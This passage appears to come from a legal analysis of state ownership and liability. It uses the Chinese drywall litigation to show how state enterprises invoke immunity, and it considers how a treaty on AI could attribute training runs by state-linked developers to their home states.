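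Litigation over Chinese drywall shows how companies use their state ties once a dispute begins. From 2009, thousands of American homeowners sued over imported drywall that gave off sulphurous gases and corroded their wiring. Taishan Gypsum, one of the main manufacturers, was several levels below its state-owned parent, China National Building Material Group. The parent claimed sovereign immunity, and a federal court in New Orleans dismissed it from the litigation in March 2016. Taishan remained a defendant and agreed in 2019 to settle for $248 million.

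While the parent was citing state ownership to claim immunity in New Orleans, China was arguing at the WTO that ownership does not make a company a public body. The two positions are legally compatible, though they look opportunistic. American immunity law covers many companies that are not state organs, so the parent could claim immunity without conceding that the sale of drywall was an act of China.

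The case is weak evidence that anyone designed the group to avoid liability. Two of the companies between the parent and Taishan were publicly traded, so raising capital is a more likely explanation for the structure. The case does show that a state company can wait until someone sues before deciding how much to stress its ties to the state.

Drafters can limit this tactic. The trans-Pacific agreement and USMCA both require each member to let its courts hear civil claims against foreign state enterprises over commercial activity in its territory, if the courts would hear similar claims against private companies. An AI treaty could also provide that if a developer claims state immunity over a training run, its home state is presumed to have controlled that run. The state should be able to rebut that presumption too.

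The strongest objection to the incentive theory is that governments seldom think about attribution when they decide what to own. Grasso and Hunter explain that governments tend to create state enterprises to build up strategic industries or to keep foreign companies out of them. The American government's stake in Intel and Saudi Arabia's creation of HUMAIN fit that description. Such governments give little weight to a possible claim before an international tribunal.

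Past behaviour may be a poor guide, however, because under the general rules ownership alone has almost no legal consequences for a state. A treaty that attached liability to ownership would give governments a new reason to adapt. They would probably start with whatever is easiest to change, such as the wording of contracts, the contents of board minutes and small shareholdings. A fund with 51% of a developer might sell 2% to escape the treaty's threshold, but few governments would give up a national AI champion to escape it.
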